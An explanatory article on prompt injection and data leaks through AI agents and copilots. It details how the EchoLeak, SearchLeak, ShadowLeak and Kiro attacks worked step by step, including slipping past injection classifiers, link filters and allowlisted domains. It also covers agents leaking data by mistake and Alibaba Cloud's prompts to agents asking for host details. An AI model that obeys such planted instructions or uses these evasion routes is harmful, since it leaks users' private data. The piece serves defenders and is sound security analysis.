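# Detecting hidden data leaks through AI tools and prompt injection in AI agents

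## How planted instructions turn an AI tool into a source of leaks

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks using tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a command line. A copilot is an AI assistant built into work software, with access to the user's files and messages. Both read private data and text written by strangers, and many can also send information outside the organisation. Attackers exploit this combination through prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. One common aim is exfiltration, which means moving data to someone who has no right to it.

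The company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022 (Rijo, *Explaining prompt injection*, 2026), and the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" that September. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and five co-authors showed that an attacker could plant instructions in material that an application would later retrieve, without interacting with the application directly. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract data this way by sending one crafted email.

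### Instructions and data in one sequence

A language model processes text in order as tokens, which are short pieces of text. All the text available to it at one moment is its context. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses the word "harness" for the software that connects a model to its instructions and tools. In a working product, the harness assembles the context from the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each tool. When the model requests an action, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context as more text.

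These pieces deserve very different degrees of trust. But as Gupta and Tembey explain in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), the model processes them as a single token sequence through the same layers, with no hard barrier between instructions and data. Developers label the pieces with tags that mark one stretch as the user's words and another as a tool's output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats such labels as good engineering practice but not as a security boundary.

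In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how reliably models recognise the source of text from its tag. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of several models, using identical passages wrapped in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the difference a tag makes. Then they gave the models text whose tag and style disagreed. When text that sounded like a user's request sat inside the tag for tool output, the classifier for one model still gave a probability of 88% for "user" and 9% for "tool". The tag is therefore only one of several cues to the source of text, and an attacker controls the others, including style. Across 1,000 simulated attempts at data theft, the success rate rose from 2% where the planted text registered least as a user's words to 70% where it registered most.

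In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who may want to extract the model's hidden instructions or get around a content rule. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places text in a web page, email, document or tool result, where a model may read it while working for someone else. The attacker needs no account on the system, and the victim may have asked only for a summary.

The damage from a planted instruction depends on what the model can do next. If the model only writes text, the user gets a bad answer. Agents also have memory that lasts across sessions, multi-step plans, and tools that reach browsers, file systems and payment services, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026). Harm can then come from a combination of actions, each of which the agent had permission to take.

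### A mail assistant at work

Suppose a small manufacturer gives its staff a mail assistant with ordinary abilities. It can read the user's inbox, search company documents, fetch links and send mail. A purchasing manager asks it to summarise the unread mail and answer anything routine.

The harness sends the model the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions and the manager's request. The model outputs a tool call, which is a request for a single action with its arguments, in this case to read the unread mail. The harness runs the call and adds fourteen emails to the context. In one of them, a supplier asks which delivery date the manufacturer has on file and links to a shipping page. Two more tool calls, a document search and a fetch of the shipping page, add the order sheet, including prices, and the page's text to the context. The model then outputs a call to send a short reply confirming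 the date, and writes the manager a summary. By now the context holds text from the operator, the manager, the company's files, fourteen correspondents and a website in a single sequence.

Nothing has gone wrong so far. The supplier, an outsider, asked for a date, and the assistant did its job by looking it up in private files and sending it out.

Another of the fourteen emails could come from an attacker. Anyone who knows the manager's address can put text into the model's context this way, and the text arrives at the same time and by the same route as the supplier's question. If it contains instructions for the assistant and the model follows them, the next tool calls carry out the attacker's instructions instead of the manager's. The model might search the company documents for something nobody at the company asked about, then send what it found in an email or in the address of a link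 it fetches. Each call runs with the manager's access rights, through tools the company approved.

The summary on the manager's screen may look normal. A leak that does not show in the answer the user sees is called a silent leak. In a slow leak, the attacker spreads the data over many small, inconspicuous transfers.

### Willison's three conditions

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that must all be present for the danger to arise: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The mail assistant meets all three. Its inbox meets the first two because it holds private correspondence and anyone can write to it. The assistant can send information out by email, but also through any web request, including one that only loads an image.

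Removing any one condition blocks the theft, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical email bot much like the one above. A hijacked assistant has nothing worth sending if it has no access to private data, for instance because it runs on a test mailbox with no company documents. If it processes mail only from trusted senders, the planted text should never enter its context. The company can also accept mail from anyone but let the assistant write only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. With this last option, the manufacturer would also have to restrict which links the assistant fetches.

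Vendors have mostly chosen to block the route by which data leaves. Writing about ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode in June 2026, Willison called this route by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making a system much less useful. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. The setting also switches off agent mode and deep research, which is a considerable loss. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, says the setting substantially reduces risk but does not guarantee protection, because connected apps and unforeseen combinations of features may still let data out.

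According to the same page, an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still produce a wrong answer. Blocking theft does not stop the hijacking. A mail assistant that cannot send anything out could still give the manager a false summary, and one that can delete messages could delete the wrong ones. Meta's rule is meant to address more of these risks. Within one session, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can "change state or communicate externally". Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking.

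In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison, posting as simonw (2025), welcomed the wider wording because the original three conditions describe only data theft. But he later added an objection to the post. The rule treats untrusted input plus the power to change state as safe when private data is absent, and Willison objected that this pair can do harm by itself. The objection holds for the mail assistant, which could still send abusive messages in the company's name from an empty test mailbox.

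### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands in a field meant for data, such as the name box on a web form, and the database runs them. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned security professionals not to take the comparison too far. David C acknowledges in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the two attacks look alike. A candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's AI system to approve the application has turned data into an instruction, as an attacker does in SQL injection.

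Prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection. Programmers stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the user's input separately, so that it cannot interpret the input as a command. This works because databases already handle commands and data differently. Language models have no such built-in separation. In David C's phrase, "there is only ever 'next token'". Defences can teach or remind a model to treat commands and data differently, but they don't change how the underlying technology works, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

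David C proposes a different comparison, with the confused deputy, a component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but the article calls a language model "inherently confusable". It therefore advises designers to use conventional safeguards to limit what the model can do, treat the remaining risk as permanent, and drop the application if they cannot tolerate that risk. One rule of thumb in the article is that a model reading a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. Applied strictly, this rule would bar the mail assistant from the order sheet while the supplier's email was in its context, so the assistant could not answer the supplier, which is the function the manager wanted.

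Attack success rates have changed since then. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, the firm Trajectory Labs made 720 indirect injection attempts, based on 72 scenarios, against three Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison, reporting this in August 2026, hoped the result was right and asked for more independent confirmation. It does not refute the NCSC's argument about guarantees, because a model can resist every attack in a test without any guarantee that it will resist the next one. Together, the result and the argument suggest that fewer attacks on the best-protected products will succeed, but that defenders still have good reason to keep monitoring those products.

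### Leaks that need no attacker

Agents also leak data by mistake, without any planted instructions. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all the computer's variables instead and exposed live passwords.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents for such mistakes on 936 office tasks. The agents could complete each task without disclosing certain protected facts, but those facts were in the material they needed to read. In one task, an HR employee asked for a candidate update to go to the hiring manager, and the agent included a sensitive background check. Depending on the agent, between 32.5% and 94.4% of tasks ended in a leak. The researchers worded the tasks to make needless disclosure more likely, for example by asking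 for a self-contained briefing, so these rates don't represent ordinary office use. The differences between types of information are probably more informative. Agents most often leaked the kind of information that has no fixed format for software to recognise, disclosing personal preferences in 84.7% of cases and credit-card details in 17.1%.

People and providers mishandle data too. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools* (Coker, 2026) describes a survey by the security vendor BlackFog in which 47% of security leaders reported exposure of sensitive data through AI tools. BlackFog has a product to sell, so the figure is better evidence of how worried security leaders are than of how often exposure occurs.

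A provider's error is easier to identify. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* describes a fault, identified in January 2026 and since fixed, that let Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential. The fault bypassed customers' data loss prevention (DLP) software, which checks files, messages and traffic for sensitive data and warns or blocks when it finds any. Microsoft said that nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see, according to Ada Derana's *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot*. If so, a control failed but no data was exfiltrated.

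The cause of a leak determines which checks can detect it. The HR task contained no planted instructions, so a screen for them would have found nothing. Scanning the outgoing message might have caught the background check, and would have been just as likely to catch it if an attacker had asked for it. Neither method would have helped much with the Copilot fault, which was an error in the provider's own code.

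### Terms for judging a detector

Three figures describe how well a detector works. For the mail assistant, the detection rate is the share of emails with planted instructions that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless emails, such as newsletters and supplier queries, that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged emails that are real attacks. A detector can have a high detection rate and a low false positive rate and still send an analyst mostly false alarms, because ordinary emails vastly outnumber attacks. Willison complains that vendors advertise figures such as 95% of attacks caught, which is a failing grade in web security. Such a figure is also only a detection rate, so it doesn't show the false positive rate or the precision.

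A detection rate also depends on what the tester counts as an attack. Gupta and Tembey distinguish the presence of a planted instruction from its success. In their experiment, 2,000 attacks on each of two models succeeded 800 times on one and 569 times on the other. A detector that catches most planted instructions may still miss many of the ones that succeed, so a detection rate means little unless its publisher says whether it covers all planted instructions or only the successful ones.

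## Attacks shown against products and attacks seen in use

The public mostly learns about leaks through AI products from security researchers, who attack a product, report the flaw to the vendor and publish once the vendor has fixed it. Their demonstrations show that data could get out, but not whether any criminal ever used the same route. To find that out, defenders have to rely on people who search websites and network traffic for planted instructions, though finding an instruction on a web page doesn't show whether an agent obeyed it.

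### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. It is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from public material, without rerunning the attack.

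The attacker's email was ordinary text and could come from any address, even though only employees can use Copilot itself.

When an employee asks Copilot a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats, and puts the passages that seem relevant into the model's context. The attack started only when one of these searches retrieved the attacker's email. To make that likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many routine office subjects. Ravia says the team didn't know how Copilot's search worked internally. Questions on various topics did retrieve the email, but Ravia gives no figure for how often.

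"Zero-click" means that the victim didn't have to click on anything, but the attack still required the victim to use Copilot, which is likely in a company that pays for it.

Once the email was in the context, the attacker could take anything else there. Ravia lists the whole chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched from the company's files and messages, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. That doesn't cover everything Copilot could search. But the planted instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive item in the context, so the attacker didn't need to know beforehand what the company kept.

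The attack got past several Microsoft safeguards, one after another. One was a classifier trained to recognise planted instructions and meant to keep them from reaching Copilot's model. The researchers worded their email as a request to the recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let it through. Ravia puts this down to a shortage of good training data, since planted instructions can be on any topic and in any tone or language.

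Another safeguard removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. An attacker can have the model write a secret into such a link, and if the user clicks it, whoever runs the server sees the full address, including the secret. The filter missed some less common ways of writing a link. It had the same gap for images, which was worse because a browser loads an image as soon as the answer appears, without a click.

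Microsoft had also given the browser a list of domains from which Copilot's page could load images, a common web defence called a content security policy. The list didn't include the attacker's server, but it did include many Microsoft domains, so the researchers searched those for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Microsoft Teams without that condition. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams requested an address on the attacker's server that contained the secret.

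EchoLeak's planted instructions also got Copilot to leave the email out of the sources it cited. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

Of these safeguards, only the classifier tried to judge what a piece of text meant. The link filter checked how an address was written, and the browser's list checked whose domain it was on, so a secret could pass both if it was sent in an unusual notation to a Microsoft address. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, but based on reasoning they rate a strict browser policy and human approval as effective against the zero-click leak. They expect monitoring of egress, meaning traffic that leaves the system, to fail even with detectors for personal data and suspicious addresses.

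Microsoft began repairs by April 2025 and deployed the full fix on its own servers in May, about four months after the report. Customers had nothing to install, and as far as Ravia knows, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack before the fix. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips the overlooked link notation and embedded images from incoming outside content. Microsoft's patches also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some situations, though Copilot may then ignore an email the user wanted it to read.

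Microsoft and Aim Labs published the flaw on 11 June 2025. Microsoft gave it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores measure how bad an attack could be, not how many attacks took place.

No customer is reported to have lost data to EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral cite Microsoft as having no evidence of exploitation, and Ravia goes further, writing that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Neither account explains how Microsoft checked. Microsoft ran both Copilot and the Teams service that forwarded the request, so it was better placed than any customer to look for traces. Its statement therefore deserves some weight, although it is a vendor's statement about its own product. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world"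 exploit of its kind, meaning that the attack worked on a product in commercial use, not that someone lost data to it.

Aim Labs presented the attack as an example of a new class, "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Willison (2025) saw no new pattern and no need for a term, because attackers had already embedded private data in links in a dozen other products and the underlying fault, that a model doesn't track where its text came from, was well known. Aim Labs also had a commercial interest in the term, since it was selling guardrails against scope violations. Willison's reading is more useful to a defender because it implies that the pattern will appear elsewhere after Microsoft has fixed this vulnerability.

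### The pattern returns in 2026

The same problem turned up in the same product a year later. *SearchLeak*, published in June 2026 by Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, describes a one-click attack on the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The victim followed a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and the link contained a search query that Copilot treated as instructions. Copilot searched the victim's mail and put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft had a step that made such images harmless, but it ran only after Copilot had finished its answer, and by then the browser had already requested the image. That request went to Bing, which was on the approved list, and Bing's servers fetched the attacker's address. In the demonstration the attacker obtained an email's subject line, which can be enough for a break-in if it contains a login code.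 Varonis says that calendar entries, SharePoint documents and OneDrive files were also within reach. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it. The Next Web reports that Microsoft had catalogued it on 4 June as CVE-2026-42824. Varonis does not mention any victims, or say whether anyone looked for them.

Amazon's Kiro, a program for writing code with the help of an agent, had a flaw that sent data out by a less direct route. The security company Mindgard found it and reported it to Amazon on 11 December 2025, according to the timeline in Mindgard's *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection*. The attacker had to prepare a code project, with instructions planted in a folder's name, according to AVID (2026), a public database of AI flaws. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) relays Mindgard's account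 of the rest. The developer had to open the project in one particular way and then send the agent any message. The agent read sensitive local files and wrote their contents into Kiro's own settings, which another feature then used to contact an outside server. The attack worked whether or not the developer had marked the project as trusted. Amazon told The Hacker News that it had fixed the flaw in its 15 January update. The details became public only in late August, and the flaw has no CVE number, so a company that tracks vulnerabilities by number would have no entry for it.

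In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, an approved Microsoft service passed data to a server that Microsoft had never approved. Varonis concludes that data can leak through any allowlisted domain that fetches addresses supplied by users. Mindgard had earlier shown that a project's instruction file could make Kiro leak local data through an image address, much as in EchoLeak. In June 2026, AWS (2026) announced another Kiro flaw, CVE-2026-10591, in which crafted instructions could make the agent write to sensitive settings files and so run an attacker's commands. This flaw is more serious than a leak, but it also starts with an agent changing the settings of the program it runs in.

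Similar attacks have worked against other vendors' agents. ShadowLeak took inbox data from ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. In July 2026 Willison described a demonstration against Claude's web-fetching tool, in which a website got the model to reveal the user's name, home city and employer through the links it chose to follow. The researchers showed the planted text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the site would not have seen it. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it blocked the attack by stopping the tool from following links in fetched pages.

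### Planted instructions on the public web

None of these demonstrations shows what attackers outside research teams are doing. Google searched Common Crawl to find out what people who plant instructions on the open web are trying to achieve. Common Crawl is a public archive of websites that publishes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each.

Google first searched for pages containing phrases typical of prompt injection, such as text addressed to any AI reading the page. It then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fit the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

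The later stages were necessary because most of the initial matches were harmless. Many came from research papers, teaching material and security articles that quote planted instructions to explain them. *Fooling AI Agents*, a study of planted instructions by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a directive to AI agents not to follow the commands it reproduces. A phrase search could easily flag this directive because it is aimed at a model, even though its purpose is protective. A company that screens incoming pages by phrases alone should expect the same poor precision.

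Most of the genuine instructions were not attempts at theft. Google found pranks, such as hidden text that changes an assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries of their pages to include certain context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Some tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by directing them to a page that never finishes loading.

Only a few instructions aimed to steal data, and these were crude. Google's example came from a website author running an experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. It also found commands meant to delete the files on a user's machine, and thought the one it examined was unlikely to succeed.

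Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the number of pages behind that percentage, which could be modest because the category started small. Four months is also a short period from which to project a trend. Google gives two plausible reasons for expecting attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated: agents are now more valuable targets, and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

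The scan's design also limited what it could find. Google searched for known phrases, but an attacker can avoid the obvious ones, as the EchoLeak email did to get past Microsoft's classifier. Common Crawl leaves out private email, pages behind a login and most social media, so the scan could not have found an attack like EchoLeak. It would also have missed a page that shows its instructions only to a particular AI agent, as in the demonstration against Claude. The scan is good evidence that competent data theft attacks were not widespread on the open web in early 2026, but it provides very little evidence about attacks sent to a company's inboxes.

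Unit 42's March 2026 study used different data, the telemetry that Palo Alto Networks collects. It reports more hostile activity than Google does. The attackers' aims it lists include leaking sensitive information, extracting an agent's hidden instructions, making unauthorised payments and destroying data. It counts 22 techniques that attackers used to build and hide their instructions.

Unit 42's main case is a scam page, first reported in December 2025, that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page was meant to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve the advertisement. Unit 42 believes this is the first reported attempt of its kind against an AI ad reviewer, and says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on one in use.

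That admission qualifies the study's claim that attackers are "actively" weaponising indirect prompt injection. Attackers are planting instructions, and some of them are plainly criminals, but Unit 42 has little information on whether the instructions work. It ranks attacks by the attacker's intent, from low to critical severity, because defenders have limited knowledge of which techniques succeed. An attack can therefore be rated "critical" even if no agent ever obeyed the instruction.

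The two studies' findings are more compatible than their tone suggests. An archive of the general web contains many sites run by hobbyists and shop owners. A security company's telemetry probably picks up more sites built to cheat people, which would explain why Unit 42 saw more determined attackers. Palo Alto Networks also sells products against these attacks and lists them in the article, so its choice of emphasis calls for some caution. Both studies found attempted attacks but no victims, which is the finding that matters most to a defender.

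### Alibaba Cloud's messages to agents

In December 2026, planted instructions came from the company whose service an agent was using. A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro had an AI agent query resources at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider, through its official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, many of the calls began to fail. Some of the failed calls returned about seven kilobytes of English text written for the agent.

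The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists the information requested in the text. It covered the computer's login name and public internet address, the email address attached to the developer's code, and the location of the project's code repository. It also covered the agent's name and model, its task, its instructions and limits, and the tools it could use. The developer pointed out that the cloud queries needed none of this.

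The agent was supposed to send the data to an address on Alibaba's own domain, according to KIberblick's *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (2026), a German report on the case. The message said that the request would be refused unless the agent complied, and that complying would unlock further requests. This would have given an agent trying to finish its task a reason to comply. Restricting the agent to approved domains would probably not have helped, since it could hardly use Alibaba Cloud without contacting Alibaba.

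To check where the text came from, the developer used a separate program that verified the server's identity. It received the same response over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain. The developer's computer had no extra certificate that would have let someone alter the traffic in transit. The text also appeared outside the official tool, but only when the request included that tool's exact identifying string. A slightly different string produced an ordinary error. All these checks came from one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

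Alibaba Cloud then confirmed in a statement on 2 December that the prompt had come from one of its anti-abuse controls. It said that frequent calls by an AI agent had triggered the control, which blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the environment the task was running in. It said it would use such details only for security. It also promised to stop using prompts as countermeasures and to act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use.

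Alibaba blamed a high rate of calls, but the developer got the prompt back for a single request. The earlier hour of heavy use may have flagged the account or the machine, though nobody has shown this. It is also unclear whether Alibaba has completely removed the mechanism. Most importantly, there is no evidence that any agent sent the data. The developer supplied none of it, and Alibaba has not said whether it received any from other customers.

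Whether this counts as an attack depends on how much of Alibaba's explanation one accepts. Either way, it was prompt injection, and unlike EchoLeak or SearchLeak, it reached a customer during ordinary work. A defender who trusted suppliers and distrusted only strangers would have wrongly trusted this text.

### Confirmed thefts

As of December 2026, none of these cases includes a confirmed theft by indirect prompt injection. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the Kiro flaw were demonstrations. Google and Unit 42 found planted instructions in use but documented no stolen data. Alibaba Cloud admitted sending the prompts, but no one has shown that an agent answered them.

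That tally covers only the cases described here, and there are reasons to expect an undercount. EchoLeak is the only case with a statement that the vendor found no exploitation. Google and Unit 42 studied the text that attackers put out, but evidence of a theft would be in the records of the company that lost the data. The victim of an attack like EchoLeak would have seen at most an odd-looking answer and had no reason to report it. The count would be low if thefts were rare, but also if they were common and hard to notice. What Google found was crude, which suggests that thefts were rare, at least on the open web and until February 2026.

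This evidence is still enough for a defender to set priorities. Planted text on public websites is the most common find and, so far, the least dangerous, so it doesn't justify having an analyst review every phrase match. The attacks demonstrated on copilots and coding agents are much rarer in use, if anyone uses them at all, but they reached private mail and files, and their discoverers have published the methods. Defending against them deserves priority in organisations that use such products.

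Each of these attacks also had a step that seemed out of place given the user's request. Copilot put private data into the address of an image when answering an ordinary question. In SearchLeak, it searched a mailbox because someone had followed a link. Kiro's agent copied the contents of local files into the program's settings, and Alibaba's service required a login name before it would list cloud resources. The vendors have since fixed these vulnerabilities in Copilot and Kiro, so searching for those exact attacks would now find little. Searching for mismatches between what the user asked for and what the agent did is more likely to catch new attacks.

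## Why conventional security tools miss these leaks

Most organisations already run software meant to stop data theft. Each tool looks for a particular sign, such as a card number in an outgoing message or a visit to a blocked website. Few compare what an agent did with what its user asked for. How much these tools miss depends largely on where the AI runs and how the data leaves. Tenable, which sells specialised tools, is too sweeping when it claims in *Detecting AI Security Risks Requires Specialized Tools* that a company's existing tools "won't detect or prevent AI security risks".

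### Data loss prevention

DLP software checks text for patterns such as the sixteen digits of a payment card, terms on a list, or sensitivity labels like "Confidential" that staff or software have attached to a document. This works well when the data leaves in its original form.

A language model can reveal confidential information in its own words, without the labels or fixed formats that conventional tools look for. Suppose the manufacturer's order sheet is labelled "Confidential", and the mail assistant tells a supplier that a competitor charges about a tenth less. That sentence carries no label and contains nothing that a pattern would match. The agents that Guo and colleagues tested leaked most where the information had no fixed format.

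DLP also needs access to the text. Neelakrishnan (2026), in *Why Your DLP Policies Fall Short*, points out that many policies inspect email attachments, cloud uploads and print jobs, but not data that moves between internal systems or into a model's context. Neelakrishnan proposes running the same content checks on an agent's final answers and on anything it writes to other systems. These checks would catch a card number copied word for word into an email, but probably not the remark about the competitor's price.

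Microsoft has built DLP rules into Copilot itself, where they can act before the model reads anything. Microsoft describes three kinds in its documentation:

- Copilot refuses to answer when the user types sensitive data, such as a passport number, into the prompt.
- Copilot answers such a prompt from internal sources but doesn't use web search for it.
- Copilot ignores the content of files and emails that carry chosen sensitivity labels, though it may still list them among its citations.

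The rule about labels is the most useful of these against planted instructions, because an attacker can't extract a document's contents from Copilot if Copilot never read them. It originally covered only files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive. In *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), Microsoft announced that it would extend the rule to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in any location, including the user's own computer, starting in mid-April. By November the rules also applied to Cowork, Microsoft's agentic assistant, according to *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Hoitingh, 2026), a monthly digest on Microsoft's data protection suite.

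The two rules about prompts deal with a different problem, employees typing in something they shouldn't, and check only the user's own words. In an attack like EchoLeak, the user asks an ordinary question, so neither rule would fire.

Files are a larger gap because Copilot's DLP doesn't scan documents that users upload into prompts. *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (Hoitingh, 1 December 2026) said that uploaded and linked files would remain unscanned until a newly announced feature reached preview. Most of what Microsoft announced with it enters preview in January 2027. Sensitive files that nobody has labelled also escape the label rule. *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (WindowsForum, 2026) describes a planned control, also estimated for January, that would keep these files out of Cowork's answers if software had already classified them as sensitive.

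Some customers may have less protection than their settings page suggests. Microsoft's default policy for Copilot prompts starts in simulation mode, so it records matches but blocks nothing. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, similarly warns that a file can be labelled "Highly Confidential" without a rule that makes Copilot act on the label. Such a rule requires one of Microsoft's more expensive licences.

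### The Copilot fault of early 2026

Even a correctly configured rule gives no protection if the product fails to enforce it. For example, a fault that came to light on 21 January 2026 let Copilot Chat summarise confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such rules. Microsoft's advisory, which TechRadar quotes, attributed the fault to "a code issue". Inboxes weren't affected, but a sent reply often includes the message it answers, so TechRadar presumes that Copilot could read incoming mail as well.

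Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. It later said it had deployed a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*. Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations the fault affected.

In the same statement, Microsoft said its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". This is fair for access controls, since users saw summaries of emails they had written themselves. It is harder to accept for the data protection policies because Copilot was not applying customers' settings, even if the settings themselves may have been intact.

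No attacker was involved, so other tools had no hostile email or strange login to detect. The administrator's screen presumably showed the rule as active throughout. A customer could have found the fault by labelling a harmless test email, putting a copy in each mail folder and asking Copilot about it. This test takes a few minutes and is worth repeating after updates, because the error was in code that Microsoft can change at any time.

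### Mail filters

A mail filter checks incoming messages for malicious attachments, links to known phishing sites and signs of a forged sender. A message with planted instructions can contain none of these. Freestone (2026) writes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* that there is "no phishing link to click" and no malicious program to run. The instructions take effect when a model reads them, but a filter built to find malware treats them as ordinary text.

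Mail filters are still needed because criminals continue to send ordinary phishing emails and infected attachments. Filters can also make planted text harder to hide. The security company Radware recommends removing invisible formatting from emails before an agent reads them, but rates this as far less effective than monitoring the agent's behaviour. The EchoLeak email read like an ordinary request and did not depend on such formatting.

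Microsoft now offers a cruder alternative, a DLP rule that administrators can create to stop Copilot from using any email from outside the organisation (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). The rule checks the sender's domain against the organisation's own list and doesn't inspect the message. It is off by default, and in August 2026 it was in preview, with general release planned for February 2027.

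This rule doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so clever wording won't get past it. For the manufacturer, though, it would block every supplier's email along with the attacker's. It also applies only to email, so a supplier's document saved in SharePoint would still be available to Copilot.

### Web gateways and lists of allowed sites

A secure web gateway is a server through which a company routes its staff's web traffic. It logs visits, blocks sites that aren't allowed and may inspect uploads. It mainly checks where traffic is going, so it can miss a leak through an AI tool when the destination is a trusted site. In EchoLeak the victim's browser contacted Microsoft Teams, and in SearchLeak it contacted Bing. At a company that uses Microsoft products all day, either connection would have looked routine in the gateway's log.

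Companies often add a cloud access security broker, which monitors how staff use online services. Tenable argues that a broker misses many AI risks because they come from settings inside the AI product. Its example is Cursor, a coding tool with a mode that could run actions automatically on a developer's machine and forward traffic to outside servers. Tenable may be right about the broker, but a gateway or the computer's monitoring software could have recorded that traffic as it left the developer's machine.

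Gateways are still good at finding staff who use AI services the company hasn't approved. They also give the company strong control over agents that run on its own machines, because it can force every request through the gateway and block any address not on a short approved list. It can't do that for an agent that runs in someone else's data centre.

### ShadowLeak and requests from the provider's servers

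Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. Users can give it access to their Gmail account and the web at the same time. In September 2025, Radware's *ShadowLeak* described how an attacker could have used this combination to steal data from a mailbox with a single email.

In the demonstration, the researchers sent the victim an email that looked like routine personnel business but contained instructions for an AI agent. Formatting could make those instructions invisible to a person. When the victim later asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails about a new employee, the agent read the planted email along with a genuine one that contained the employee's name and address. It then followed the instructions and opened a URL on the researchers' server that included those details. The victim didn't have to click on anything and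 saw no sign of the request to the server.

OpenAI's safeguards stopped the first versions of the attack, and later versions worked only some of the time. Radware says the final version succeeded in every test but does not report how many tests it ran.

EchoLeak and SearchLeak relied on the victim's browser to load an image. In ShadowLeak, the agent's own browsing tool made the request that leaked the data, from OpenAI's cloud. The employee's computer exchanged data only with ChatGPT, sending a question and receiving a report. Radware concludes that web gateways, monitoring of employees' computers and browser security policies could not have detected or stopped the leak.

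Radware didn't test any of those products, and it advertises its own protection for agents on the same page. The conclusion is still sound, because a gateway can only inspect traffic that passes through it, and this request went from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's. But the claim doesn't extend to every security tool a company might own. The planted email still had to arrive in a mailbox, where a filter could have examined it.

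Radware also found that ChatGPT would display images only from certain addresses, but saw no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open. Only OpenAI could have imposed one, because a customer's list of allowed sites has no effect on a browser that OpenAI operates.

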